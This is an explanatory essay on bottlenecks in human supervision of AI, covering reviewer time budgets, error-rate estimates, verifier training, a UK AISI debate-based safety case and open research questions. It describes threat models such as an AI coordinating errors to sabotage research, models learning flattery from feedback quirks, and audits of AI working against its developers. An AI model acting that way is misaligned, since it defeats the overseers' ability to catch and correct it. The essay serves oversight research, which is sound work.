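In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) name five bottlenecks in human supervision. People have limited attention and throughput, and they can't confirm work beyond their own knowledge, which the paper calls "expertise-limited verification". Their judgement is also biased and shifts with context, they disagree about values, and they have difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The researchers argue that people's judgements need amplifying to stay reliable as AI systems produce more behaviour to monitor and move beyond unaided human expertise.

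Hiring more people relieves a shortage of attention, but it helps with a shortage of expertise only if there are experts to hire. When OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts, there was hardly anyone to hire who already understood the proofs.

### Where to spend the hours

Suppose an organisation has ten reviewers who together work 16,000 hours a year, and its AI systems produce a million reasoning steps a year. Spreading the time evenly gives each step 58 seconds, which is too little for almost any check described so far, so the organisation has to choose which steps to check.

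A team with 10,000 hours for checking could spend an hour on each of the 10,000 steps that could do the most harm. This works only if someone can rank the steps before checking them. Ranking may be easy for actions, since deleting a database is riskier than renaming a file, but it is hard for reasoning, because when an argument needs every step, all of the steps have the same stakes.

Checking by stakes also requires very accurate human verdicts, because each one decides whether something dangerous goes ahead. If 100 of the 10,000 steps are flawed and reviewers miss 18%, as the lawyers in *FindTheFlaws* did, 18 dangerous steps get through. The organisation could assign more reviewers to each step, but it could then check fewer steps. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking which code people no longer read.

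The remaining 6,000 hours would be enough for six-minute checks of 60,000 of the other steps, chosen at random. A sample this large would show roughly how often the AI makes mistakes, but would leave the mistakes in the 930,000 unread steps uncorrected. Random checking therefore suits work in which a few errors do little harm and the organisation can correct the AI once it learns the error rate.

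The verdicts in a random sample don't need to be perfect, but the organisation does need to know how often reviewers are wrong:

**Share of steps that are flawed = (share objected to − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)**

With an 18% miss rate and a 4% false-alarm rate, reviewers will object to about 4.8% of the steps when only 1% are flawed. An organisation that knows both rates can calculate the true figure of 1%. If it believes the false-alarm rate is 3%, it will instead estimate that 2.3% of the steps are flawed. When flaws are this rare, an error of one percentage point in the assumed false-alarm rate can more than double the estimate.

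The organisation could also use its hours to label steps and train a verifier model on them, which would then check all million steps. At six minutes per label, 16,000 hours produce 160,000 labels, a fifth as many as PRM800K has. This approach can tolerate careless mistakes scattered at random, because a model trained on enough labels learns the general pattern. But if reviewers regularly accept steps that leave out an important condition, the verifier will learn to accept such steps throughout the million. The labelled steps also have to resemble the ones the verifier will check.

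*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) makes a related argument mathematically. It treats human feedback as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information. Once a model has learned what the feedback can convey, further training fits it to the quirks of the people giving the feedback, which could explain why models learn to flatter. More labels alone may therefore not be enough. Nobody has measured the capacity of such a channel in a real project, so an organisation can't yet use the theory to decide when to stop collecting labels.

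Reviewers may also get worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that training on the approval of mentally worn-down raters would produce systems that reward poor oversight. It recommends auditing approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved half of the pull requests without a comment, and a developer who used those approvals as training labels couldn't tell which ones followed a careful reading.

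A verifier can still catch mistakes that people miss. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed changes to its code. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that, in a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai website. Engineers had missed these bugs, so a third is a real gain, but the figure doesn't measure how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

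### What a safety case based on debate needs from people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI's alignment team sketched one for an AI trained through debate to do research inside an AI company. The AI would work in a data centre with no outside connection, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days, and would send back something like a research paper.

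A model that imitates human judges, rather than people themselves, would decide each debate, so the approach resembles training a verifier on human labels. The argument holds only if people's verdicts have limited systematic error on the questions that debates produce, and the imitation adds only a limited amount more. Random errors matter much less, because the team expects them to cancel out during training. The team considers good human input one of the hardest parts of the case.

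The team suggests gathering evidence from trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare judges' verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects well. Without known answers, researchers can check whether verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases, but they would miss biases that nobody has identified. The team also doesn't know how low the error rate has to be.

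The sketch can tolerate some mistakes because it covers only low-stakes settings, in which a few bad actions can't cause serious harm. As an invented example, suppose that sabotaging a project takes at least 20 bad actions, and the AI takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.5%. It would make five errors on average, and if the errors were independent, the chance of 20 or more would be less than one in a million. An AI that coordinated its errors would be much more likely to succeed, so the team proposes resetting the data centre after each task.

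The team also keeps training the AI while it is in use so that its error rate doesn't rise as the work changes. The team doesn't think anyone could make a strong safety argument from the sketch with current techniques.

Wei Dai raised another problem in response to the sketch. Debates might ask judges kinds of questions they had never considered, and the judges would either give confused answers or need a great deal of time to think. Geoffrey Irving replied that people can often tell where their knowledge runs out. Physicists, for example, saw that Newton's theory failed in some conditions before they had a replacement. Judges could similarly decline to answer questions beyond what they understand, though people would then be unable to use some of what the AI knows. Dai thought that some subjects, such as the theory of rational decisions, were too confused for this to work.

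### Open questions about human supervision

UK AISI asks in *Cognitive Science*, a list of research priorities, whether giving raters more time helps training when it also means fewer labels. The answer depends partly on whether raters make the same mistakes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a six-minute judgement is wrong 10% of the time and a one-hour judgement 5% of the time. Three quick judgements take less than a third as long as the slow one, and if their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if everyone makes the same mistake on 5% of the steps, and only a longer look would correct it, the majority is wrong nearly 6% of the time, more often than the slow judgement.

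The best amount of time to spend checking may also vary from step to step. UK AISI cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly on both very easy and very hard questions, since extra thought changes little, and asks whether people judging AI work do this. A reviewer who did would give up early on the hardest steps, which is sensible only if those steps then count as unchecked.

The Institute also asks whether to give more weight to confident raters, whether to pool several raters' answers, and whether letting them discuss a case first would help. Confidence might not be a reliable guide, since people in the photograph study who disagreed about an inference still felt fairly sure of their answers. Raters helped by weaker AI systems may ignore the help or follow it uncritically, and the Institute asks how to avoid both.

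Some of its questions are about the debate methods themselves. It suggests running prover-estimator debate with human participants, testing whether cross-examination prevents debaters from exploiting ambiguous words, and measuring how much the outcome changes when people's answers change slightly.

In audits of AI systems that might be working against their developers, software would first pick out suspicious activity, and people would confirm it before anyone took costly action. The auditors may not know the code they are reading, and by default nearly all the work they see might be fine. If one step in 1,000 is flawed and each step takes six minutes to check, an auditor will work for about 100 hours between flaws, or more than three weeks of a 1,600-hour year. UK AISI is looking for ways to keep people alert under those conditions.
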